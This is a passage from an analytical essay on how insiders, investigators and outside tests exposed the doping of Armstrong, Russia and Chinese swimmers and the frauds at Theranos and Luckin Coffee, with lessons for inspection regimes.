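The British newspaper *The Sunday Times* published an article by David Walsh in July 2001 about Armstrong's work with Ferrari, who was about to stand trial in Italy for sporting fraud. Armstrong learned that the article was coming and gave the news to another publication first. Walsh then found insiders. O'Reilly told him about the backdated prescription, and he contacted the Andreus in late 2003. Both accounts became public in 2004. Armstrong sued the newspaper and O'Reilly for libel, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Lance Armstrong Agrees to Pay $5 Million to Settle False Claims Allegations* (2018). He called Betsy Andreu bitter and vengeful.

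The first people able to compel testimony were in a business dispute. SCA Promotions, a Dallas company, had promised Armstrong $5 million if he won the 2004 Tour, but refused to pay after the allegations appeared. The case went to private arbitration, where Frankie Andreu testified under subpoena in October 2005. In January 2006 Armstrong swore that he had never used a banned drug, and 3 Wire Sports' *Lance Armstrong under oath* reproduces his testimony. SCA settled for $7.5 million before the arbitrators ruled. Because the hearings were confidential, the public did not hear the true account of Armstrong's doping that Andreu had given under oath.

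Fear also kept people quiet. During the 2004 Tour Armstrong rode up to Filippo Simeoni, an Italian who had testified against Ferrari, and told him, "I can destroy you." Prentice Steffen, a doctor whom *L'Équipe* quoted in its report on the 1999 samples, temporarily lost his job with another American team because its managers feared repercussions.

### Landis, the prosecutors and USADA

The first lead USADA acted on grew out of an earlier case. In 2008 it pursued Kayle Leogrande, a little-known American cyclist, for using EPO, although it had no positive test. Tips about his suppliers led it to look into doping in Southern California, and it came to believe that Landis might have useful information. On 12 April 2010 Paul Scott, who lived in Southern California, told USADA's science director what he knew about the Postal Service team's doping, including its transfusions. Eight days later Landis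 met USADA's chief executive, Travis Tygart. On 30 April Landis emailed some of the same details to the president of USA Cycling, the national federation.

Federal prosecutors in Los Angeles were by then investigating the team, and USADA postponed most of its interviews out of respect for their inquiry. The prosecutors dropped the case in February 2012 without bringing charges. USADA asked them for the evidence that had not come from the grand jury but received none. It interviewed most of its witnesses between mid-March and mid-June, and charged Armstrong on 28 June.

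*Statement From USADA CEO Travis T. Tygart* reports that 26 people gave sworn testimony, 15 of them riders. Eleven had been Armstrong's teammates. Hamilton described Armstrong injecting EPO during the 1999 Tour and having blood drawn in a Valencia hotel the next year. George Hincapie, the only rider on all seven of Armstrong's winning Tour teams, said Armstrong had supplied him with EPO. Accounting records from a Swiss company that Ferrari controlled showed more than $1 million in payments from Armstrong.

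Armstrong sued to stop the case, lost, and then declined a hearing, so nobody cross-examined these witnesses, a weakness the Montgomery case did not have. But the Montgomery ruling depended on a single witness, whereas Armstrong would have had to explain why so many people, several of them still his friends, were telling the same lie. In January 2013 he admitted doping in a television interview.

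USADA said that none of its evidence came from American law enforcement. It could not compel testimony before a hearing, but it benefited from investigators who could. Vaughters gave his full account only when federal investigators called him. Levi Leipheimer, another teammate, had already testified to the grand jury under subpoena, and USADA thought this was why he was ready to talk when it contacted him nearly two years later. Italian police supplied documents through WADA, including emails from 2010 in which Armstrong asked Ferrari's son whether Ferrari would sign a statement denying "systematic" doping.

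The ban came almost 16 years after the conversation in the hospital, eight years after O'Reilly's and Betsy Andreu's accounts became public, and 28 months after Landis met Tygart. USADA went back to 1998, beyond the Code's eight-year limit, by arguing that Armstrong's lies and threats had suspended the limit.

### Witnesses whom testers had already caught

Testing played some part in this case, because it had caught both Landis and Hamilton before they spoke publicly about Armstrong. Landis, whose disclosures opened the case, won the 2006 Tour but lost the title after testing positive for testosterone during the race. Hamilton served a two-year ban after a 2004 test found another person's blood cells in his blood, and a second positive test ended his career in 2009.

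It is hard to say how far positive tests led the riders to talk. Landis denied doping for years, sometimes under oath, and came forward only in 2010. He still risked losing old friends in cycling and being prosecuted for lying to the people who had paid for his defence. But he had already lost his place at the top of the sport, which active riders stayed silent to keep. Most of the other riders talked only after USADA or prosecutors had approached them. The case would probably have opened later, or perhaps never, if Landis had passed his test in 2006.

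A witness who has tested positive is also easier to attack. Armstrong's team said Landis had "zero credibility", and Armstrong's lawyers called Hamilton a proven liar. USADA answered with witnesses who had not tested positive, and with four riders who swore that Landis had told them the same things while he was still competing.

Testing may also have helped by forcing the team to involve more people. In 1999 a man on a motorcycle followed the Tour with EPO for Armstrong and two teammates. When the team switched to transfusions in 2000, the riders took a private flight to Valencia and gave blood with the team director, two doctors and a trainer in the room. Hamilton could name all of them. The EPO test caught none of these riders that summer, but it led them to use a method that was harder to keep secret.

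### What made people speak

USADA's witnesses signed affidavits under penalty of perjury, and those who had spoken to federal agents or the grand jury risked prosecution if they lied. As with Jones, the threat mattered only if somebody could expose the lie. Armstrong lied under oath in the SCA case, when only a few people had contradicted him and others were still protecting him. By 2012, a rider who denied everything risked being contradicted by a dozen colleagues who might already have told the truth.

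The main thing USADA could offer witnesses was a shorter ban. The Code allowed it to cut a ban by up to three-quarters for "substantial assistance", and the six witnesses who were still racing each received six months instead of the usual two years. According to INRNG, the bans ran from September to March, so they covered much of the off-season. The riders also lost results, and five witnesses gave up the chance to ride at the 2012 Olympics.

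Marty and colleagues thought that what the riders had done could hardly justify the gap between a six-month ban and a life ban, because Armstrong's doping was much like that of many others. They accepted unequal treatment in exchange for information, provided officials offered everyone the same deal. USADA invited Armstrong to cooperate, and he refused. It also accused him of supplying drugs and of threatening a teammate with losing his place on the team for not following Ferrari's programme, which makes the gap easier to defend.

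Landis also stood to gain money. In June 2010 he sued Armstrong under the False Claims Act, an American law that lets private citizens sue over fraud on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered. Landis argued that the team had taken Postal Service money while breaking a promise to follow cycling's rules. The Justice Department joined the suit in February 2013, as SBS's *Lance Armstrong settles U.S. federal fraud case for $5 million* reports, a month after Armstrong's confession. Armstrong settled in 2018 for $5 million, of which Landis received $1.1 million, or 22%. Cyclingnews' *Lance Armstrong settles federal lawsuit for $5 million* adds that Armstrong paid another $1.65 million towards Landis's legal costs and admitted no liability.

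The reward probably mattered less to Landis than one might expect from the total. He had met USADA about two months before he filed the suit, he waited eight years for the money, and in the meantime agreed to repay almost $500,000 to donors he had misled about his own doping. The law allowed the suit only because the team's sponsor was part of the federal government rather than a private company.

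## Russia: what happens when a state controls the laboratory

Armstrong's team had to hide its doping from the testers, whereas in Russia the testers worked for the government that was covering up the doping. Officials at the sports ministry decided which positive samples the Moscow anti-doping laboratory would report, and the FSB, the state security service, helped to swap athletes' urine. This is the doping case most like a treaty violation, because the violator was a government whose own institutions carried out the measurements.

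### The Stepanovs and their emails

Vitaly Stepanov worked for RUSADA, Russia's anti-doping agency, and his wife, Yuliya Stepanova, was an 800-metre runner. Play the Game, a Danish organisation that promotes ethics in sport, recounts that Stepanov told several WADA officials about a secret doping programme in February 2010, during the Vancouver Winter Olympics. They took no action. Sports Illustrated's *'60 Minutes:' WADA received 200 emails from whistleblower* (2016) reports that he later sent WADA about 200 emails and 50 letters, and that the agency told him it had no power to investigate inside Russia.

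In 2018 WADA defended its inaction in a statement that Sports Integrity Initiative (2018), a news site, examined. Stepanov had come to WADA in 2010 with no evidence except his word. Under the 2009 Code, WADA could only pass his information to RUSADA and the IAAF, the bodies responsible for Russian athletes. He was accusing both of covering up doping, so a referral would have exposed him to the people he was informing on. WADA has a point, because a rule that sends every complaint about a national agency back to that agency is useless when the agency is part of the scheme.

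The critics reply that Stepanov was not WADA's only source. In December 2012 the Russian discus thrower Darya Pishchalnikova emailed WADA's president, describing how officials covered up positive tests. In July 2013 the *Mail on Sunday*, a British newspaper, published a detailed exposé. In May 2014 WADA published a report by observers at the Sochi Winter Olympics who had noticed state interference in the laboratory there. The Sports Integrity Initiative adds that the 2009 Code required WADA to monitor compliance and facilitate investigations, and that WADA had investigated Armstrong under the same rules.

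WADA also had few people working on the case, and its lack of legal power to search offices or compel testimony does not explain that. Jack Robertson, a former US Drug Enforcement Administration agent who became WADA's first chief investigator, told ProPublica that he looked into Russia for three years and asked WADA's leaders several times for more staff, but they told him there was no money.

A test helped break the deadlock. In 2013 Stepanova was banned for two years because of abnormal values in her biological passport, and she then began giving WADA information herself. Robertson told the couple to contact Hajo Seppelt, a reporter for the German broadcaster ARD, and Stepanova secretly recorded coaches and other athletes. With a superior's permission, Robertson also gave Seppelt information, because he expected a story so sensational that WADA would have to commit resources. ARD broadcast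 the documentary on 3 December 2014, almost five years after the conversations in Vancouver.

Robertson says that even then WADA's president, Craig Reedie, wanted to settle the matter quietly with the Russians. Robertson asked Travis Tygart of USADA to put pressure on WADA, and Tygart wrote a letter urging it to act. WADA disputes this and points out that it launched a $1.4 million investigation within seven business days of the broadcast. Both accounts could be true, since the letter may be one reason WADA moved quickly.

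### What the first commission found and missed

WADA gave the investigation to Richard Pound, its founding president, Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor, and Günter Younger, a German police officer. Their 2015 report, *The Independent Commission Report #1*, described corruption at almost every stage of testing in Russian athletics. RUSADA's sample collectors routinely took bribes and warned athletes of surprise tests. Some athletes used false identities to avoid giving samples. Grigory Rodchenkov, who directed the Moscow laboratory, demanded money to conceal positives. In December 2014 he destroyed 1,417 stored samples shortly before a WADA visit, although WADA had told him in writing to keep them.

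The commission could not compel anyone to speak, and coaches and athletes had been told not to cooperate. Robertson read athletes transcripts of conversations in which they had admitted doping. They did not deny that the voices were theirs, but they still denied doping. The recordings therefore mattered more than anything the commission could have learned from interviews alone.

Testing worked much better when outsiders did it. In June 2015, half a year after the documentary, a private testing company visited a training centre for race walkers in Saransk. Coaches delayed and obstructed its officers, but six of the ten walkers tested positive. On another occasion, a testing officer had to use evasive manoeuvres to protect the samples from interference.

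The commission missed the ministry's role. Pound and colleagues reported that they could not corroborate allegations that the ministry directly influenced RUSADA and the laboratory. Stepanova had recorded coaches and athletes, who were not close to the minister. Rodchenkov was much closer to the state, since he could ask the minister directly for laboratory funding and spoke with the FSB every week, but the commission was investigating him as a suspect. Robertson says that Rodchenkov had already confessed to swapping samples and that the commission had his admissions in writing. Pound responds that the commission found no concrete evidence that the state was manipulating the process.

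### How a positive disappeared

By May 2016 Rodchenkov was in the United States. On 8 May the CBS programme *60 Minutes* reported on conversations with him that Stepanov had recorded, and on 12 May *The New York Times* published Rodchenkov's account of the Sochi Games. A week later WADA appointed McLaren to investigate and gave him 57 days to report. WADA published his findings in two volumes, in July and December, as *The Independent Person Report* (2016).

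From 2011, when a first analysis at the Moscow laboratory suggested a banned drug, staff found out the athlete's name and reported the result to Yuri Nagornykh, the deputy sports minister. He replied "SAVE" or "QUARANTINE". If he replied "SAVE", the laboratory entered a negative result in WADA's database, ADAMS, and falsified its own records to match. McLaren counted more than 500 positives that the laboratory had reported as negative.

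The chemical analysis had worked in every one of these cases. The laboratory was good at finding drugs, and in 2012 Rodchenkov and a colleague published a method that could detect steroids for longer after use. The same year he devised a mixture of steroids, nicknamed "Duchess", that athletes' bodies cleared quickly. He also tested athletes before they left for the London Olympics to make sure they would pass. None of the Russians tested positive at those Games. When the International Olympic Committee (IOC) later retested its stored samples, 11 Russians tested positive.

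The scheme could be exposed if a sample left Moscow before it was destroyed, because retesting the urine could show that the database entry was false. In autumn 2012 WADA unexpectedly asked the Moscow laboratory to send 67 samples to the one in Lausanne. Rodchenkov replaced the urine in the A bottles of ten athletes he knew to be doping, but he could not open the tamper-evident B bottles. The FSB then began looking for a way to remove the caps, and in February 2013 its officers managed to take one off and screw it back on. They tested the method at the student games in Kazan that July.

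At the Sochi Olympics in February 2014, foreign experts worked in the laboratory, so Rodchenkov's team could not simply enter false results and swapped the urine samples instead. Athletes had frozen their own clean urine in the months before. At night the team passed sample bottles through a hole in the wall, from the secure area into a room next door. An FSB officer took the B bottles away and brought them back open. The team poured out the dirty urine, filled both bottles with the athlete's clean urine, and returned them through the hole before morning.

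### Testing Rodchenkov's word

Rodchenkov was hard to rely on as a witness. The first commission had disbelieved one of his explanations and named him as the centre of a scheme to extort money from athletes. According to Nation's *Salt, coffee used to change failed Russian samples*, he had also worked for the FSB and reported to it on WADA. He had a reason to be truthful with McLaren, since a lie could have led to his deportation from the United States. But McLaren did not want to depend on that, or on other witnesses, many of whom were afraid to talk, so he worked out what physical traces Rodchenkov's story would have left if it were true and looked for them.

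McLaren started with the bottles, because no witness he interviewed had ever seen an FSB officer remove a cap. A specialist in tool marks experimented on unused Sochi bottles and showed that the caps could be removed and replaced without damage that an untrained eye would notice. But the tools left scratches inside the caps that were visible under a microscope. McLaren's team examined 44 B bottles from Sochi and found such marks, including on the bottles of twelve medallists.

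The next check was for salt. When an athlete gives a sample, an official records the urine's specific gravity, a measure of its density. Rodchenkov said he had matched the clean urine to this figure by adding table salt to make it denser or distilled water to dilute it. If he had, some samples should contain abnormal amounts of salt. Six had more than a healthy person's urine can contain, and two had too little to have come from a healthy person.

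A Russian expert told the news agency TASS that this made no sense, because someone who added salt only until the urine reached a normal density would end up with a normal amount of salt. But urea and other substances also contribute to urine's density, so someone who reaches a normal density by adding salt alone will end up with too much salt.

Rodchenkov's account predicted that most of the DNA tests would show nothing, because athletes on the protected list had supplied their own clean urine. In the 19 samples that McLaren's team checked, the DNA matched the athletes' own, so an investigator who looked only for foreign DNA would have cleared all 19. Two samples from women's ice hockey players, who were not on the original list, contained male DNA.

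McLaren also had samples that WADA had seized in Moscow in December 2014. Rodchenkov had drawn up a list of 37 dirty samples before WADA's visit, and the FSB's specialists, whom the staff called "magicians", opened bottles for him overnight. McLaren's team examined 26 samples from the list. Ten had DNA mismatches or other inconsistencies. All the bottles had scratches except one, which nobody had needed to open.

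Taken together, this is strong evidence that somebody swapped urine on a large scale, but it is much weaker evidence against individual athletes. The IOC punished Russians who had competed in Sochi, and 39 of them appealed. In February 2018 the Court of Arbitration for Sport (2018) found enough evidence of a violation in 11 cases and cleared the other 28 athletes. It also shortened the 11 athletes' Olympic bans from life to a single Winter Games. The court stressed that its job was to judge the 39 individual cases, not to decide whether a scheme existed.

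The IOC (2018) complained that the judges had ignored the proven scheme in the 28 cases and had demanded a higher level of proof than before. The complaint is understandable, but a scratched cap shows only that someone opened a bottle, not that the athlete whose name is on it had doped or knew about the swap. Under a treaty, where the accused party is the state, inspectors would only have to answer the easier question of whether tampering took place.

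### Two copies of one database

McLaren asked for the Moscow laboratory's computer records and stored samples but received neither, because Russian criminal investigators had sealed the storage area. In November 2017 WADA announced that it had the laboratory's internal database, with all test data from January 2012 to August 2015. The copy came through unofficial channels. WADA (2017) did not name its source, but most accounts credit an insider.

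WADA's staff reconstructed the database, checked that it was authentic and recovered hidden content. Younger, by then head of WADA's investigations, warned the sports federations that the data alone might not prove a violation. They would have to combine it with McLaren's emails, sworn statements, forensic evidence and the results Moscow had entered in ADAMS, according to the International Paralympic Committee's *WADA meets with International Federations*.

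To get the rest, WADA restored RUSADA's status as a compliant agency in September 2018, on condition that Russia hand over the official database by the end of the year and allow stored samples to be reanalysed by mid-2019. National anti-doping agencies and athletes condemned the decision, saying that Russia had only accepted an IOC decision to suspend its Olympic committee and had never admitted the state's role. Russia missed the first deadline. According to WADA (2020), its investigators retrieved the data and samples in two missions, in January and April 2019.

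In January 2019 the Dutch anti-doping agency called for independent experts to check whether all the Russian data were genuine (Dopingautoriteit, 2019). WADA was unusually well placed to check, because it could compare the official copy with one it had obtained in 2017. Suspicious results in the earlier copy were missing from the official one, and WADA concluded that someone had manipulated the data. RUSADA lost its compliant status again. SwimSwam's *Seven Russian Aquatic Athletes Among More than 300 Sanctioned* reports that in 2026 RUSADA had still not met all the conditions for getting it back.

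An inspector who receives records only from the inspected party has little to compare them with. In this case, the insider's copy made the official one useful, and the deletions pointed investigators to results that someone thought worth hiding. WADA would not have obtained the samples without the 2018 bargain, though the bargain's critics were right that Russia had not been honest.

On 30 April 2026 WADA published the outcome of the project, which it calls Operation LIMS after the database. Twenty-three anti-doping organisations had imposed 302 sanctions on 291 Russian athletes, and four cases were still open, according to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper. Weightlifters and track and field athletes received about two-thirds of the sanctions. The Athletics Integrity Unit's *LIMS Cases a Milestone for Integrity in Sport* describes how 14 World Championship and Olympic medallists in athletics were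 among those punished, and how officials reallocated medals from events as far back as 2005.

WADA's president, Witold Bańka, called it the most successful investigation in anti-doping history, which is plausible by number of athletes. But McLaren identified 695 Russian athletes whose positive or potentially positive tests officials had worked to conceal, more than twice the 291. The two groups may not overlap completely, and some athletes were banned by other routes. The last sanctions also came more than ten years after the tests.

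### What it cost the insiders

The Stepanovs left Russia and went into hiding in the United States. Russians called them traitors. Stepanova lost her salary as a police officer, a job she had never done. The arrangement shows how the state rewarded its athletes for staying silent. Robertson, who had run informants for most of his career, said that he had never met two people with purer motives and that Stepanova had served her full ban without asking him to shorten it.

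Stepanova asked only to compete at the 2016 Rio Olympics as a neutral athlete. The IOC let Russian athletes into the Games if their federations cleared them, but it excluded any Russian who had already served a doping ban. Two people familiar with the decision told ProPublica they believed the rule was meant to keep Stepanova out. It excluded the runner who had exposed the system, while athletes who had said nothing were allowed to compete. Her husband told Sports Integrity Initiative, "Whoever speaks loses everything and must start from scratch."

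Rodchenkov also lives in hiding in the United States. McLaren promised several other witnesses never to name them, and he did not try to interview anyone living in Russia, because people there had been afraid to speak to the first commission. Nearly everything the public learned from named insiders therefore came from people who had left Russia or were about to leave. A government that can stop its experts from travelling could make such disclosures much rarer.

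### WADA's turn to investigations

The 2015 Code, which took effect a month after the documentary, gave WADA the power to run its own investigations. WADA replaced its single chief investigator with a department, which had processed 214 cases by September 2018. In 2017 it opened Speak Up, a confidential reporting channel that received 209 reports by the end of that year. The four reports by Pound and McLaren cost $3.9 million, a large sum for an organisation whose entire 2017 budget was $29.7 million.

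Other bodies have also set up confidential reporting channels. The International Testing Agency (ITA), which runs anti-doping programmes for more than 75 federations and event organisers, says that reports through its channel rose by 68% in 2024. The rise shows that people are willing to use such a channel, but not how many reports led to a case.

The separate standard for investigations that takes effect in 2027 makes much of this mandatory. Anti-doping organisations must investigate whenever there is "reasonable cause" to suspect a violation, and they may not reveal a confidential source's identity unless the law requires it or the source agrees in writing. They must also share intelligence with one another but may withhold it if sharing would expose a source, which addresses the problem Stepanov faced. In the standard, WADA also suggests that in important cases an investigator help tell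 the athlete about a positive test in person and explain how cooperating could shorten the ban. Officials would then be using positive tests to recruit informants like Landis and Stepanova.

WADA's new powers let it demand documents under its own rules and investigate a national agency, but not search a ministry. When a national agency refuses to cooperate, WADA's main remedy is to declare it non-compliant. Russia has had that status on and off since 2015.

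### Positive tests that nobody heard about

In Russia the state hid positive tests. In a later case, the Chinese authorities reported positive tests to WADA, but the public heard nothing for more than three years. Officials had carried out 60 tests at a national swimming competition in Shijiazhuang, held from 31 December 2020 to 3 January 2021. Twenty-eight tests, from 23 swimmers, were positive for trimetazidine, a heart medicine banned in sport (Cottier 2024, *Summary Report*).

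CHINADA, the Chinese anti-doping agency, decided that the swimmers had ingested the drug through contamination and closed their cases. It told WADA of its decision in June 2021, and WADA accepted the explanation. Some of the swimmers competed at the Tokyo Olympics a month later. *The New York Times* and ARD, the broadcaster that had shown the Stepanovs' recordings, first reported the cases in April 2024.

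WADA said in its defence that it had reviewed the file and had no grounds to reject contamination. It commissioned Eric Cottier, a Swiss prosecutor, to examine how it had handled the case. He found no favouritism towards China or outside interference, and he judged WADA's decision not to appeal reasonable. CHINADA (2024) welcomed the result and said the report made clear that this was a case of group contamination.

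Cottier's final report was more critical of both agencies than these summaries suggest. Swimming World's *Final Report on Chinese Doping Cases Casts Blame on CHINADA* notes that the Chinese agency broke the rules by not provisionally suspending the swimmers. WADA did not challenge this or other procedural lapses. Cottier also found WADA's record-keeping poor and its silence curious. He thought that, with so many positives among top swimmers, WADA could at least have discussed the case formally and recorded a clear decision not to act. ABC News' *Lawyer says Chinese doping case handled 'reasonably'* reports that WADA's executive committee set up a working group on these criticisms.

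Critics, with Tygart among the most vocal, accused WADA of helping to bury the results and objected that it had chosen its own investigator. Their best argument is about procedure. Contamination normally affects only the penalty, but here the national agency found no violation at all, and no independent panel ever heard the evidence in public.

None of this proves that the swimmers doped. Twenty-three people who test positive for the same drug at the same meet might have eaten the same contaminated food or been on the same doping programme, and a urine test cannot distinguish between the two. The laboratory had done all it could. What happened next depended on whether China's own agency wanted to look further, and whether WADA would use the investigations department it had spent years building on a case that already came with an explanation.

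## Three corporate frauds: Theranos, Luckin Coffee and Volkswagen

Regulators who check companies have much the same problem as WADA had in Moscow, because they usually work from records and equipment that the company chooses to show them. The blood-testing company Theranos, the Chinese coffee chain Luckin and the carmaker Volkswagen all got past such checks. Employees exposed Theranos, people filming in coffee shops exposed Luckin, and an exhaust measurement on the road exposed Volkswagen.

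### Theranos: failures its own checks had found

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 and promised a small machine that could run any blood test on a few drops from a fingertip. The machine Theranos used on patients, the Edison, never ran more than 12 kinds of test. The company ran most tests on other manufacturers' analysers. Holmes and the company's president, Ramesh Balwani, hid this from investors and raised more than $800 million, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Brief for the United States as Appellee* (2023). The brief is the prosecution's account, but it is based on trial evidence, and juries convicted both defendants.

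A few outsiders had found the problem years earlier by testing. The drug company Celgene found that Theranos's results did not match those of a conventional laboratory. In April 2012 Celgene told Theranos that it would stay with standard methods, the Mountain View Voice reports. Pfizer had found a Theranos report on the device "not believable". But these companies were only deciding whether to use the product, and investors received different information. Holmes added Pfizer's logo to a report that Theranos had written, and one investor, Daniel Mosley, considered this "Pfizer" report the most extensive evidence that the technology was reliable.

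Erika Cheung joined Theranos's laboratory in October 2013, straight from university and a few weeks after the company began testing patients in Walgreens pharmacies. Part of her work was quality control, in which laboratory staff run samples with known values on a machine before using it on patients. If the machine gets these wrong, they should not use it. In November she reported that an Edison machine was failing its checks for vitamin D. According to Fox Business' *Elizabeth Holmes trial*, she testified that an employee then left out some of the data so that the machine appeared to pass, and staff ran a patient's sample on it. She said this happened often, and that nobody had defined which results counted as outliers.

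Theranos's test for the defect in its product worked, as did the Moscow laboratory's tests for doping, but in both cases the people in charge of the results got rid of the inconvenient ones.

Cheung complained to colleagues, managers and Balwani, who asked what qualified her to raise concerns and whether she wanted to work there. Her colleague Tyler Shultz took similar concerns to Holmes. He and Cheung also spoke to his grandfather George Shultz, a former US secretary of state on the company's board, who dismissed their concerns. Cheung resigned in April 2014. Adam Rosendorff, the laboratory director, resigned that November after raising his own concerns with Holmes and Balwani and taking steps to preserve evidence.

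### Why the first inspection found so little

Inspectors had visited the laboratory in December 2013, a month after Cheung's first warning. They found only minor deficiencies, and the laboratory kept operating with what Rosendorff called a clean bill of health.

The Edisons stood in a room that staff called Normandy. Rosendorff testified that, on Balwani's orders, nobody could go in or out on inspection days. Holmes had emailed about the inspectors' route through the building and the areas they should avoid, and an employee replied that staff would cover the bulletin boards with paper. Holmes's lawyer suggested that this was to protect trade secrets. "Who would pin trade secrets to a bulletin board?" Rosendorff answered. But he agreed that he had not hidden the room and would have shown it to the inspectors if they had asked.

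The inspectors had some reasons not to ask. Engadget's *Theranos blood test tech supposedly went unchecked for years* (2015), citing The Verge, reports that Theranos had registered its technology as a "lab-developed test", a category with less oversight. Inspectors also tend to ignore equipment marked for research and machines not used for patient results. Theranos was already using Edisons on patients, though perhaps not many. According to Courthouse News, Holmes's lawyer suggested at the trial that the company ran about ten patient samples in November 2013 and 17 in December, but Cheung could not confirm those figures from memory.

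Theranos and the prosecutors disagree about whether this was concealment. The U.S. Attorney's Office says Theranos deceived the regulators by leading them along a route that included only other companies' machines. After a later inspection, Theranos pointed out that the regulator had not found that it improperly hid the room. Holmes's email and the covered bulletin boards support the prosecutors, but the route worked only because nobody asked what else was in the building. Inspectors of a declared data centre could make the same mistake.

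### The article and the second inspection

In the spring of 2015 Holmes and Balwani learned that John Carreyrou, a reporter at the Wall Street Journal, was investigating Theranos. Carreyrou later said that he could not have broken the story without Rosendorff, Shultz and Cheung, and that Shultz and Cheung were essential as corroborating sources (interview quoted in Dark Daily). A single source would have been easier to discredit. At the trial, the defence presented Cheung as a junior employee who had seen a small part of the company for six months. It was much harder to say this of Rosendorff, who had run the laboratory.

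By May, Holmes and Balwani had worked out who the sources were, and Holmes threatened to sue them. A man who appeared to have been following Cheung delivered a threatening letter from the company's lawyers. Around the same time, Cheung began talking to the federal laboratory regulators.

Inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that oversees clinical laboratories, arrived unannounced in August and September. In a letter to Theranos, CMS (2016) called its visit a "recertification and complaint survey", meaning a routine renewal combined with an inquiry into a complaint. The letter does not name the complainant, but one of its findings closely matches what Cheung described. Theranos had no quality control procedure for the Edison before 15 May 2014, a few weeks after she left. The company produced data to show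 that staff had run checks before that date, but it could not explain how they had decided how many to run or what counted as a pass.

The complaint mattered more because Theranos had stopped using the Edison by July 2015. An inspector who watched the laboratory that autumn would have seen ordinary machines, as in 2013. The evidence was in old quality control records, and inspectors needed a reason to go through them. Fortune (2016) reports that in October 2014, 29% of the checks on the company's own devices gave results outside the range that Theranos itself considered acceptable, and that staff kept using the machines.

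The inspectors also found problems beyond the Edison. Their most serious finding, "immediate jeopardy" to patients' health, concerned haematology, and one of the failures behind it involved a commercial Siemens analyser. But they did not confirm everything the insiders reportedly alleged. By Theranos's account, CMS made no findings on claims that an employee had deleted quality control data or that the laboratory had cheated in proficiency testing, in which laboratories analyse samples from an outside body. The lack of a finding does not show that these claims were false.

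Carreyrou's article appeared on 15 October 2015, while the inspection was still going on, so it did not trigger the inspection. Holmes responded on live television that the company's own device could run every test the laboratory offered, when the laboratory was running none of them on it. The public had to decide whether to believe a newspaper with mostly unnamed sources or a famous founder, and the CMS findings of January 2016 made that decision much easier. Theranos later voided every result from the Edison and closed its laboratories under a settlement with the agency. At her trial, Holmes conceded that the CMS report had vindicated the concerns that Cheung and Shultz brought to her in early 2014.

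The findings came 26 months after Cheung's first internal warning. She and Shultz had spent the early part of that time trying to persuade people inside the company, none of whom stood to gain from agreeing with them. A reporter could publish what they knew but could not enter the laboratory. The inspectors could enter it without a search warrant because Theranos needed its certificate to operate, and they already had that power in 2013.

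### Luckin Coffee: counting the customers

Investigators exposed Luckin Coffee without needing access to its offices. The company opened its first shops in 2017 and had about 4,500 in China by the end of 2019. By then it was Starbucks' main challenger there, and its shares traded in New York. Late that year, a group of investigators suspected that it was exaggerating its sales. Binder (2020), in *The Big China Short*, describes how the organisers sent 1,510 people to more than 600 shops to film customers with mobile phones.

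Short selling could pay for work on this scale. A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and hopes to buy them back at a lower price before returning them. If someone shorts 1,000 shares at $40 and the price falls to $10, buying them back costs $10,000, and the short seller keeps $30,000 minus the borrowing fee. If the price doubles instead, the loss is $40,000, and it grows if the price keeps rising. Someone with evidence of a fraud can therefore make a large profit by shorting the company's shares before publishing it.

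The investigators filmed 981 full days of trading, each at a single shop, for a total of 11,260 hours of video. They chose shops so that the mix of cities and locations matched that of the whole chain. They counted customers on the video to get the number of orders, and collected 25,843 receipts to learn how much people bought and what they paid. The average order had shrunk from 1.38 items in the second quarter of 2019 to 1.14 in the fourth. They concluded that Luckin had inflated the number of items each shop sold per day by at least 69% in the third quarter and 88% in the fourth.

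Inflation of 88% means Luckin reported 188 items for every 100 it sold. The receipts also suggested that it overstated the average price by at least 12.3%. If both estimates are right for the fourth quarter, reported revenue per shop was about 2.1 times the real figure (1.88 × 1.123).

The sample of 981 shop-days was tiny, about a fifth of what the chain traded in a single day. But chance is very unlikely to produce a gap this large over so many full days, so the main risk was that the investigators had picked quiet shops or missed customers. Luckin could invent sales in its accounts with little effort, but to inflate the video counts it would have had to fill hundreds of shops with people without knowing which shops would be filmed or when.

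On 31 January 2020 Muddy Waters, an American short-selling firm, published the 89-page report on Twitter. The firm had not done the fieldwork. It said it had received the report from an unnamed source, considered the work credible and had taken a short position. Luckin's shares fell 11% that day and the company denied the allegations, according to The China Project's *Luckin Coffee denies fraud allegations that sent stock price tumbling* (2020). That is a small fall for a company whose sales are really half of what it reports, so most investors evidently doubted the report. Citron Research, another short seller, defended Luckin (Ding, *Luckin Refutes Short Seller's Fraud Allegations*, 2020).

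Two months later Luckin announced that a committee of its board was investigating fabricated transactions worth about 2.2 billion yuan ($310 million) in 2019. Fortune (2020) reports that the company had also used fabricated transactions to inflate some of its costs. Such schemes often include invented spending because it helps explain why the invented sales brought in no cash.

The announcement confirmed the central accusation but not the report's exact percentages, and the committee had not yet independently verified the total. It is also unclear how much credit the report deserves, because companies have their annual accounts audited at that time of year and the auditors might have found the false transactions anyway. The investigators were clearly the first to point to the fraud publicly, and they did so without a subpoena or any help from inside the company. Their method would not work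 at a closed facility, because it depended on shops that anyone could walk into.

### How often short sellers are right

A short seller also profits from a false accusation if other investors believe it for a few days. The law professor Joshua Mitts argued in "Short and Distort" that short sellers writing under pseudonyms do this on a wide scale, by publishing untruthful articles and trading in options around them. Carson Block, who runs the short-selling firm Muddy Waters, contends in a white paper (Block 2022) that Mitts's own data show investors largely perceived the articles as correct, and accuses Mitts of conflicts of interest. Block has an obvious conflict too, and investors' belief in an article does not show that it was true.

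Nessim Mezrahi, writing in The D&O Diary, considers short sellers' reports unsuitable as evidence in shareholder lawsuits because of their conflicts of interest: short sellers choose when to publish and profit from the reaction. He prefers the work of investigative journalists. The US Securities and Exchange Commission says that short selling helps prices reflect what people know about a company, but that people could also use it to manipulate prices.

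Research on short sellers offers a way to tell better fraud accusations from worse ones. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Looking Under the Hood of Activist Fraud Campaigns* (2024) summarises a study of short sellers who publicly accuse companies of fraud. The researchers found a link between how heavily investors had shorted a company before the accusation and how its shares performed afterwards. The link was stronger when a short position was expensive or risky to hold, for example when borrowing fees were high or the share price was rising. Accusers who doubted their own evidence would be less likely to take such a position, so taking one suggests that they believe the accusation.

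Companies that opened an internal investigation after a short seller's report were later more likely to be removed from the stock exchange and to face enforcement action by the Commission. Luckin followed this pattern.

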